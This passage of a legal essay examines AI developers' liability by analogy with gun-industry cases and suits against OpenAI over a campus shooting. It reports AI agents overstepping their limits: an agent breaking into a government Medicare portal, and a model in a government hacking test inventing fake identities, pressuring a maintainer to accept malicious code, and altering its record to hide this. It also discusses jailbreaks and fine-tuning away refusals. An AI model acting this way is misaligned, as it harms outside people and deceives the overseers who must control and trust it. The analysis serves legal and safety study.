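A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2022, and an appeals court revived it in 2024. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act barred it. Justice Elena Kagan took her test from an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Failing to prevent a crime rarely makes someone an accomplice unless another law imposes a duty to act. A merchant who sells ordinary goods on the open market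 is not an accomplice, even if he knows that some buyers will misuse them.

Kagan compared the gun makers with the social media companies in *Taamneh*, which had merely let terrorists use a service open to everyone, and with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy had joined in a small-town doctor's illegal drug trade, selling him at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor used. It gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after federal narcotics officials warned it that law-breaking doctors were buying from it.

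Mexico itself said that the gun makers sold to everyone on equal terms. The makers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico had not named the corrupt dealers or given reason to think the makers could identify them. The makers' lack of controls on dealers was a failure to act. The cartels' favourite rifles were also popular with law-abiding buyers, and no law required tamper-proof serial numbers.

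Offering everyone equal terms is one mark of a common carrier, and here it also helped the firearms makers show that they were not accomplices. A developer that offers everyone the same model with the same refusals could make the same argument. But some developers unlock extra abilities for chosen customers. A developer that did this for a customer the police had warned it about, and then offered him a discount, would look more like the pharmacy.

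Kagan did not decide whether the makers had proximately caused Mexico's losses. She doubted that knowingly supplying a rogue dealer could be enough on its own, but did not rule it out. Mexico names five Arizona dealers in a separate suit. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the predicate exception may require an earlier finding of guilt or liability, which would make the exception useless to most victims. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Mexico failed mainly because it had not tied its claims to particular breaches of statute. In her view, Congress meant legislatures, not courts, to decide what duties gun companies have. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* and the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, which is friendlier to the Act, both concluded that the ruling leaves room for other suits.

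The decision helps OpenAI less than its result suggests. Mexico had to prove complicity only because the Act barred its negligence claim. Kagan accepted that responsible manufacturers "might well impose constraints" on their distributors to reduce crime. That concession did not affect whether the makers were accomplices, but negligence depends on what a responsible company would do, so in a negligence case the same concession would be nearly the plaintiff's whole argument.

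### What survives the statute

In 2012 a Missouri woman named Janet Delana called a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill. Days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and she killed her father with it the same day. In 2016 the Missouri Supreme Court held that the Act barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her claim for negligent entrustment. The shop settled for $2.2 million.

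Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a chapter in a gun-control group's guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, lists the requirements for a negligent entrustment claim. State law must recognise the claim, and the defendant must be a seller who knew or should have known that the recipient was likely to use the gun dangerously. The Act defines sellers as importers, dealers and ammunition merchants, so the exception does not cover a company that only manufactures guns. This probably rules out the possibility that Wesley left open in *Hamilton*.

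The killer at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012 used a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. Families of the children and staff he killed argued that selling a military-style rifle to civilians was itself negligent entrustment, because some civilian was bound to misuse it. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's supreme court rejected that theory because the sellers had no particular reason to expect that the mother would let a dangerous person have the rifle. The same objection would defeat a claim that releasing a capable model to the public is entrustment to every criminal who later uses it.

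But the court voted four to three to allow a claim about advertising. The families said Bushmaster's advertisements broke Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by promoting the rifle for combat-style attacks. The majority held that this general consumer law was "applicable to" the marketing of guns and so met the predicate exception. The dissenters thought Congress had meant laws specifically about guns, and two federal appeals courts had earlier read the exception more narrowly than the majority did. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2022 the insurers of Remington, Bushmaster's bankrupt owner, settled for $73 million. No jury decided whether the killer had seen the advertisements or whether they had influenced him, which would have been the hardest part of the case to prove.

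With the predicate exception in mind, New York and several other states have since passed laws requiring gun companies to use reasonable controls against misuse. Everytown Law's *2026 PLCAA Manual* (2026) lists these laws as a "new avenue" for plaintiffs. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to strike down New York's law. The state laws establish much of the duty to victims that the New York court had refused to create in *Hamilton*, and they do so by statute, the route Jackson thought Congress had left open.

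A marketing claim like the one in *Soto* would be hard to bring against the main frontier developers, who tell users not to plan violence and advertise their models for work and study. It would be easier to bring against a company that sells access to a model by advertising that it never refuses anything. That company's customers would also have seen the advertising before they bought access, so the plaintiff could more easily show that it influenced them.

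### Pistols that users can convert

A "switch" is an illegal, coin-sized device that fits on the back of a Glock pistol and makes it fire continuously while the shooter holds down the trigger. Glock does not make switches, but Chicago sued the company over them in 2024, and New Jersey and Minnesota followed. *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, sued in October 2026, blaming Glock for making its pistols so easy to convert. The gun industry's defenders, such as Knighton (2026) in *Delaware Sues Glock Over What Third Parties Do With Third-Party Designed Switches*, object that the company is not responsible for other people's crimes.

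Some states have regulated gun design directly. A New York law of May 2026 requires that guns sold there be hard to turn into machine guns, and gun groups have sued to stop it (Vielkind 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). Connecticut banned the sale of pistols that people can "readily" convert. Glock told a federal court that the ban does not cover its pistols and is unconstitutionally vague if it does (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). In October a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban (Dwyer 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). Glock sued Maryland over a similar law in November (Knighton 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*).

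Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its refusals is similar to fitting a pistol with a switch that makes it fire automatically. The developer built in a limit, knew that some users would remove it, and released the model anyway. New York's highest court considered a similar problem in 1980, after a worker's hand was crushed in a moulding machine whose owner had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the alteration, even if it could have foreseen it, because a maker need not design a machine whose safety features nobody can defeat. Six years later the court recognised an exception for a machine deliberately built to work without its safety feature.

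Developers of open-weight models might fall within that exception, since they publish the weights partly so that people can alter the model. But most people who alter one are teaching it a language or a company's paperwork, which is legal. Almost no civilian has a lawful use for a switch, so the law can ban switches without banning pistols. But a ban on the software that removes a model's refusals would also ban the software people use for useful fine-tuning.

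The bigger difference is in the safer designs available. Glock can change the shape of a few parts and still sell a working pistol. In late 2025 it announced that it would discontinue most of its models, and it reportedly altered their replacements so that common switches would not fit. Nobody has yet found a dependable way to build refusals that survive determined fine-tuning. A developer can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals exposes less, but for many risks the only sure precaution is to keep the weights private. A ruling that would require Glock to redesign its pistol might therefore prevent an open-weight developer from publishing at all.

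Developers that keep their models on their own servers have a weaker excuse than Glock, because they can still correct the model when a jailbreak appears, while Glock cannot alter the millions of pistols already in people's homes.

Any legislature that regulates removable safeguards will face the argument Glock made in Connecticut. The test in the Future of Life Institute's bill is whether a model's refusals were "reasonably robust" against jailbreaks, which is no clearer than "readily converted". A specific measure, such as how many hours a skilled tester needs to get past the safeguards, would be fairer to developers.

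### The Florida State University suits

In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in a Florida federal court in May, Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI and the man accused of killing her husband, Tiru Chabba. Chabba worked for a food service company and was at the university on business when he was killed. At least three other women have filed federal suits against OpenAI. Reese Gourley, a survivor from Pennsylvania, also named more than a dozen of its affiliates (Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* name Sam Altman personally.

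Joshi alleges that the accused man talked to ChatGPT for months, and that "any thinking human" who had followed the conversations would have realised he was about to hurt people. She says OpenAI should have built a chatbot that ended such conversations and passed them to an employee who could alert the police. She also says the company released GPT-4o in 2024 despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and battery.

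OpenAI says it could not have known of the plan, had no duty to warn and does not sell a product. In its October motion to dismiss three of the suits, it also argued that a chatbot is not liable for a third party's criminal use of factual information, according to Law360. Joshi also disputes its free speech defence. No ruling on the motions to dismiss had appeared by early December.

The 2005 Act would almost certainly prevent Joshi from suing the handgun's maker on the theories she uses against OpenAI. Congress chose to protect gun makers, and a judge in Florida has no power to extend that protection to OpenAI. The difference looks perverse, since the maker supplied the weapon and OpenAI supplied at most some help with using it. It can be taken as a reason to protect OpenAI or to stop protecting gun makers.

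OpenAI must therefore rely on state law to argue that the crime was somebody else's, and Florida's law is less favourable to defendants than New York's. In a 1992 case about a man injured by a buried power cable, Florida's supreme court held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care. In 1997 the same court held that K-Mart could be liable after a clerk sold a rifle to a man too drunk to fill in the form legibly, and the man shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. But in 2001 a Florida appeals court threw out Miami-Dade County's suit against the gun industry, which it saw as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts.

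The K-Mart clerk could see the warning signs. The main factual dispute is whether OpenAI had comparable ones. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) argues that the chatbot gave neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer. That may well be right if each question is read separately. Joshi's case depends on reading them together, and a jury that does so will already know about the shooting. The fairest evidence would be a blind test, in which reviewers read these conversations mixed with many harmless ones and try to identify the dangerous user.

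Joshi must also prove that ChatGPT made a difference. Her complaint says that the accused man relied on its instructions for a shotgun, that the shotgun failed to fire, and that he then killed her husband with a handgun. Because the shotgun killed nobody, she needs to show that other answers helped the accused man, or that a refusal or a call to the police would have stopped him. The argument about calling the police is probably her best, but it depends on a duty to report that OpenAI denies having.

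### Florida's own case

Besides the criminal investigation, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in a Florida state court on 1 June 2026 (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026)). The suit reached a federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court, ruling that the state's consumer protection claims did not belong in federal court even though they rested partly on a breach of federal law (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

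On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an emergency order against OpenAI (Bonifacic 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). The order would bar the company from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). He also wants a state law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

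The emergency request resembles the city lawsuits that led to the gun statute. Jackson described those suits as attempts to use litigation to make companies adopt safety measures that no legislature had required. A judge who decided how OpenAI may develop its next model would be doing a regulator's job with evidence from only one company and no technical staff. Uthmeier's proposed statute avoids that problem, but its use of the word "participate" is unclear. A chatbot that explains to a hunter how a shotgun works takes no part in a crime, but giving a killer the same explanation may or may not count as participating.

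### After the sale

After Glock ships a pistol, the company does not learn who owns it and cannot stop anyone from firing it. By contrast, according to Joshi, ChatGPT was still answering the accused man's questions from OpenAI's servers shortly before the attack. She describes ChatGPT as something OpenAI "monitored, and controlled".

Most of Wesley's reasons in *Hamilton* depend on that loss of contact. OpenAI dealt with the accused man directly, with no distributor, dealer or thief in between, and could have closed his account at any time. Federal agents told gun makers almost nothing about how criminals had used their products, whereas OpenAI had the man's conversations with its model. Fox could not identify the maker of the gun that disabled him, but Joshi knows which company's model answered the questions and can ask the court for the records.

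A developer that runs its own model is therefore in a position more like the gun shop's than the factory's. But the developer decides whether to respond to each new message, so it can stop when a user starts making threats, and it can base that decision on the whole conversation so far. A dealer who sells a pistol to a calm customer cannot take it back when he later hears threats. This difference is a reason to expect more of a developer than of a dealer.

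There are also reasons to expect less liability. The K-Mart clerk was looking at one customer, while no employee reads most conversations with ChatGPT. Treating text on a server as the company's knowledge would go well beyond the entrustment cases. In the suits over a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, however, the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the attacker's account. The clerk also handed over a weapon, whereas much of what a model tells a would-be killer is in any gun manual. A court should give less weight to the developer's contact with him if the model's answers added nothing to what he already had.

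With open weights, the contact ends at release, as it does for Glock. If the accused man had used an open-weight model on his own laptop, his victims might never have learned which one unless the police found the conversations there. Without knowing the model, they would have had the same trouble as Fox finding someone to sue.

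## How acting on its own changes who is liable for a model's harm

In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI can blame the man accused of the shooting. Telephone companies, websites and gun makers have all defended themselves by blaming the person who used their product or service to do harm. An AI agent can now cause harm that no person intended, which leaves its developer with no one else to blame.

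### What the human wrongdoer does for a supplier

A supplier has a stronger defense in court when a human committed the wrong. The gun makers in *Hamilton* benefited because there is no general duty to control other people, and Section 230 covers only other people's words. A company also cannot aid and abet a wrong unless somebody else commits it. A deliberate crime can also break the chain of causation between a supplier's carelessness and the injury.

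None of this helps a developer much when its own agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. The developer is then more like a builder whose crane has fallen into the street. Even if the developer loses a defence, the victim must still show that it owed her a duty, was careless, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

The strength of a developer's third-party misuse defence depends on what the user asked for. When a model only answers a question, as ChatGPT allegedly did in Florida, a person still has to decide to act on the answer, so the developer can make all the usual arguments.

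Suppose instead that a user tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account, and it does. The stranger can still sue the user if the police find him. But the developer can no longer argue that its model merely supplied information. A person who knowingly carried out the same order would be liable along with the user. The developer will answer that its agent was only the user's tool. That may not be enough, because courts tend not to treat a crime as breaking the chain of causation when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a reasonable developer would have trained the agent to refuse such orders, the user's order is a weak defense.

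Many instructions are less clear. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a user who told a model to make money, and the model then hacked into bank accounts. The user may have been careless to give such a vague order to such a capable agent, but he did not ask for a theft. In two incidents in June and July 2026, the people who set the task did not want it to affect anyone outside their organisation.

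### Two incidents in 2026

In June, OpenAI was researching medical spending with an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

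OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for nine days. OpenAI has since apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)).

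Computer crime laws usually require a person who meant to get in without permission, and OpenAI maintains that the Medicare breach was unintentional, so prosecutors have no obvious offender. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, which included considering compulsory incident reports and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent that. A version for AI could let a court convict a developer for poor precautions without proof that anyone at the company intended the break-in. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia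 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The July incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could hack. It asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure their full ability, it gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An OpenAI model did something similar in one of 35 runs.

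In the worst case, the Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the investigation found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

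AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm, contacted the people affected and tightened its controls. It also accepted part of the responsibility. It had left the internet open without dedicated monitoring and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it had to exceed the task's limits to succeed. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In October AISI (2026) described alignment failures, in which the model does not reliably act as intended, as another contributing cause.

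If the code had gone through and damaged people's computers, the victims could have accused AISI of careless testing. They could also have accused Anthropic of careless training and of letting a tester switch off its filters. Neither AISI nor Anthropic could have blamed a criminal. A product claim would have been difficult because that configuration of the model was not on sale. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it could not have shared the blame with a separate user.

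### The employer comparison

Some scholars would treat a company as the employer of its AI agents. An employer is liable when its delivery driver carelessly causes a crash, partly because it directs the work, profits from it and can usually afford to pay. Much of this is also true of a company whose AI agents work for it. Someone injured by such an agent would only have to show that, in the course of its work, it did something that would have been wrong for a person to do. She would not need to find the mistake in its training.

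Ramakrishnan points out that an employer is liable only for wrongs within the scope of the job. Suppose a user sends an agent online to buy party supplies, and it cheats a stranger in a transaction that has nothing to do with the party. An employee who did this would be acting outside that scope, and his employer would probably owe nothing. The Medicare agent's break-in is easier to place within that scope, because the agent broke into the portal while looking for the kind of figures OpenAI had asked for.

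It is also unclear who the employer would be. The user gives the orders, but the developer trained the agent and often runs it on its own servers. Courts face a similar problem with temporary workers, and usually ask who had the right to control the work at the time. Under that rule, the employer would often be the user, who may have little money and no understanding of the model. In the July test, it would probably have been AISI, not Anthropic. A developer that publishes its model's weights would escape liability as an employer. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not liable when he later commits a wrong while working for somebody else.

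In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral in 2022, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount, and the tribunal ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for California's legislators, quotes the tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who thought it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

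*Moffatt* is a good precedent for holding companies responsible for what their software tells customers, but it is not really a case of vicarious liability. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so he did not have to decide whether the chatbot had been careless. The airline owed Moffatt a duty because he was its customer, and a stranger could not have claimed that duty. The decision binds no other court, and it concerned the company that used the chatbot, not the one that developed the underlying model.

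### When is a model careless?

A court that treated an AI agent as an employee would have to decide whether the agent had done wrong. This is easiest when the wrong looks deliberate, as when an agent hires a killer to achieve its goal. But most accidents involve carelessness, and a court decides whether a driver was careless by comparing her with a reasonable driver. There is no agreed standard for a reasonable model, and a model that simply produces a diagnosis may not have weighed the risks at all.

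Several scholars suggest judging negligence statistically, so that a model that diagnoses illness would be negligent if it made more mistakes than competent doctors do. But once nearly all competent doctors use the model, their error rate becomes the model's, so the model can never fall below the standard. Courts could avoid this by fixing the standard at the error rate doctors had without AI, though after ten years patients would reasonably expect better.

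There is no human standard for many of the jobs a frontier model does. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. No human profession does that assistant's job. A court could compare the assistant with other AI agents, but it would have to decide whether those agents should share the assistant's design, its computing power or only its task. It would also have to decide whether to count software that another company had built around the model.

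Even an agreed standard for judging a model's behaviour could lead a court to overlook the conduct of the company behind it. Suppose a user asks whether a wild mushroom is edible, and the model repeats an error from a database that its developer supplied. The model had no reason to distrust the database, so its behaviour was reasonable, but the developer may have been careless in choosing it. Or suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots that she is suicidal, and a week later asks another of its chatbots for the heights of nearby buildings. The second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation, even though the company did.

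Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should judge the developer's care, not the model's. This is persuasive for accidents like these but less satisfactory when an agent cheats someone, because negligence law may then give the victim no claim, no matter how careless the developer was.

### Fraud without a fraudster

Suppose an online business owner tells an agent to keep the business profitable, and the agent cheats a woman out of her savings to do so. She cannot sue the owner or the developer for fraud, because neither knowingly lied to her. Her negligence claim fails because her loss is purely financial. A lender who relied on accountants' faulty report lost for the same reason in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), as it had no contract or other special relationship with them.

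Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader who carelessly lets his parrot escape. If someone buys shares because of what the parrot says about the market, the trader is not liable for her losses. Existing law treats the developer of an AI agent that commits fraud the same way, though most people would see a large difference between the two cases.

The gap also covers harms that aren't financial. Ramakrishnan also imagines a shop that uses an AI system to detain suspected thieves. The developer has tested the system badly, and it locks an innocent customer in. False imprisonment requires intent, and the developer did not intend to imprison anyone. Most courts recognise no duty to take care not to imprison someone by accident.

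Services Australia might have had a similar difficulty if it had sued OpenAI under American law. Its staff spent days investigating the breach and fixing the weakness, but the agent apparently damaged nothing. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court held that electronic messages are not a trespass to a computer system if they neither damage it nor impair how it works. The federal computer crime statute lets some victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access and does not allow suits over negligently designed software. Ramakrishnan thinks a court that wanted to help such a victim would have to create a new duty.

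He accepts that making developers vicariously liable for their agents' intentional wrongs would fill much of the gap. But it would not cover others who contributed to the harm, such as a testing company that grossly failed to notice an agent's tendency to defraud people, or a cloud provider that kept running the agent despite strong evidence of that tendency. He would rather change negligence law, which can apply to all of them.

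### Duties borrowed from other laws

Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The law of fraud or false imprisonment would define the harm, but courts would still judge the developer by negligence law's test of reasonable care. The woman who lost her savings could sue the developer, but she would lose if it had tested and trained the agent carefully, whereas under vicarious liability she would win even then.

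He considers a general duty to prevent financial loss or distress too broad, because it could make a programming teacher liable for a pupil's online frauds, or a developer liable for users' grief when it retires a model they have become attached to.

One of his reasons for the narrower duty is that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Another is that a developer makes its agent, whereas an employer only hires its staff. He also cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The dissent objected that the loss was purely financial, but the majority relied on the allegation that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud.

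The bank had warning signs about one particular man, whereas a developer may know only that models sometimes deceive people. But a developer whose own tests had shown an agent inventing identities to deceive someone would be in much the same position as the bank.

It can be hard to say what an agent's conduct would have been "if a person did it". Fraud requires a lie, but an airline employee who gave Moffatt the wrong discount rules could have used the same words whether dishonest or confused. The record of a model's reasoning does not always show whether it was dishonest or mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack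 would harm real people. A jury would probably conclude that a human who behaved like this was making excuses, but nobody knows whether that inference is sound for a model. Courts could avoid some of the difficulty by starting with conduct that is hard to explain as a mistake, such as creating fake identities.

Legislatures have begun to define harm in this way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have safety plans. These plans must address, among other dangers, models that act with no meaningful human control and do what would be serious crimes if a person did them. The states enforce these requirements, so neither act gives the defrauded woman a claim.

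### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A new duty does little for a plaintiff who cannot prove what the developer did wrong, but courts have helped people in this position before. In 1863 an English court let a jury infer negligence when a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, because barrels do not usually fall on people unless someone was careless. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

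Ramakrishnan would extend the idea to negligence claims over AI models. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury without an expert to explain the developer's mistake. The jury could then find the developer careless, but would not have to, and the developer could respond with evidence of its precautions. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine: behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, and behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. Either would include a chatbot that leads a user to kill a relative by endorsing his delusion that the relative is plotting against him.

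The inference is weaker for models than for barrels, because a barrel normally stays in place if people position it carefully. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in models from other developers. If leading models generally misbehave in this way, one model's misbehaviour is poor evidence that its developer took less care than its competitors. The shared misbehaviour might show that all the developers were careless to release such agents, but that is a much harder case to win.

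The better reason for the rule is that the developer has the test results and most of the experts, so it is fair to expect the developer to explain what happened. A court would still have to be careful when someone else had changed the safeguards. AISI had switched off the filters in its test, so a jury could not safely have put the whole blame on Anthropic.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

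Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that another person or entity was at fault.

The legislature acted before the problem had become common. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The bill's supporters did not want to wait for the courts. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a sponsor of the bill, said judges had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to ordinary products liability law.

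The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it handles roadworks. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. Under the bill, the company cannot blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the design or testing was inadequate. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by excluding arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The final wording largely addresses that objection because it expressly allows evidence of foreseeability and keeps the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

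It also makes the section weaker than it first appears. A developer cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the two arguments may be hard to separate. The legislature's analysis describes the bill as blocking the claim that an AI system acted unforeseeably, which does not fit the text. A sensible reading would bar a developer from arguing that an agent's independence was itself unforeseeable, because the developer was selling that independence, but would let it show that a particular injury was unforeseeable.

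The section also gives victims no new claims. The woman cheated by the online business would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty. A similar law in Florida would not help the families there either, because OpenAI blames the accused man, not ChatGPT.

### Law-following agents and legal persons

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Ramakrishnan and three co-authors, proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws. The law could impose duties on an agent without giving it a person's rights. Designing agents this way would prevent some harm and help courts recognise a malfunction, because an agent built to obey the law has plainly failed when it does something that would be burglary if a person did it.

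Laws are often vague and differ between countries, so an agent that stopped whenever some law might apply would be of little use. Limiting the requirement to serious crimes would mostly solve this, but it would not ensure that agents follow the requirement reliably. AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave real people alone, partly because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

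Legal personhood would go further by letting a victim sue the agent itself. The law already treats companies as persons, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If an agent had its own insurance, a victim could collect without having to find out whether the user, the developer or a data supplier was to blame. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue instead that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have more to lose from conflict with people. Some advocates also believe AI systems may come to have interests that deserve protection, but that would not settle who should pay for the harm they do.

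The first argument against legal personhood for AI agents is that they have no money unless somebody provides it. A legislature that can make a company fund its agents can just as easily make the company insure the public. It is also unclear what the person would be, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, retrain it or delete it. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy that companies might profit from AI systems and then escape liability for the harm those systems cause. The Future of Life Institute, whose model bill would deny AI systems personhood, wants frontier models to come under the same liability rules as cars and power tools. Idaho and Utah already forbid AI personhood by statute.

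Making an agent a legal person need not excuse its developer, any more than hiring an employee excuses an employer. But it would give developers a separate wrongdoer to blame, as telephone companies, websites and gun makers have had. A developer could then argue that the agent had cheated the woman out of her savings, even though the developer had created the agent. She would then be suing an agent that probably owned nothing.

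## How the ability to refuse changes a developer's duties

A pistol fires for anyone who pulls the trigger, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help a user commit a crime, or to commit one itself when doing so would finish a task. American tort law has no special rule about refusals, so courts will have to apply older doctrines about safer designs, industry custom and the duty to protect strangers.

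### Four kinds of control

People who think a developer should have stopped a user may mean that the model should have refused, that a filter should have blocked the reply, that the company should have closed the account, or that the company should have told the police. Each of these steps requires different knowledge.

| Control | What the developer must know | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
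| Trained refusal | Which kinds of request are dangerous, before anyone makes them | Stays in the weights until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Outside filter | What dangerous requests or replies look like, which it can update at any time | Works only if the person running the model installs it |
| Closing an account | Which account broke the rules | Impossible, because there are no accounts |
| Reporting a user | Who the user is and whether he is likely to hurt someone | Impossible, because the developer never sees the conversation |

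A mistaken refusal also does less harm than a mistaken account closure or report. A hunter who gets a needless refusal can rephrase his question or look in a manual. A novelist who loses her account may lose months of work, and if the developer reports her, armed police may come to her door. A court could therefore reasonably expect a developer to refuse on fairly slight suspicion but report only on strong evidence.

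The law also distinguishes between hurting people and failing to protect them. When a model gives a killer useful advice, the developer's own system has contributed to the harm, so the ordinary duty of care probably applies. Reporting the killer would protect strangers from a third party, which Americans generally have no duty to do without a special relationship. A plaintiff can therefore establish a duty more easily by arguing that the model should have refused than by arguing that the company should have called the police.

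### Proof that a refusal was possible

In a design-defect case, the plaintiff must usually show that a safer design was feasible. This is difficult in suits against gun makers, because an ordinary pistol cannot distinguish a burglar from a householder. Someone suing an AI developer can often use the developer's own model as evidence that a safer design was feasible. If the model refused a plainly worded request but complied when the user called it fiction, the developer evidently thought refusal was right and could achieve it some of the time. A competitor's model that refused both versions would be stronger evidence.

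A model that declined every question about guns would have refused the killer, but few people would call that a better design. The plaintiff must show that a model could refuse conversations like the killer's and still answer most of the innocent ones that resemble them, and that a refusal would have made a difference. The developer can reply that users get past every known safeguard, so one failure does not prove a defect. A jury would then have to consider how much effort the killer needed to get past this one.

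Over-refusal is a weaker excuse for developers when an agent acts on its own. Many people ask about ammunition for legitimate reasons, but very few legitimate tasks require an agent to invent identities and deceive a stranger, as Claude did in the UK government's test. Training an agent to stop before it does this would block few legitimate tasks, if the training worked.

Competitors' safeguards matter in negligence cases too. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. If every other leading model refuses to help with a certain poison, a developer whose model explains it will need a good reason for allowing that.

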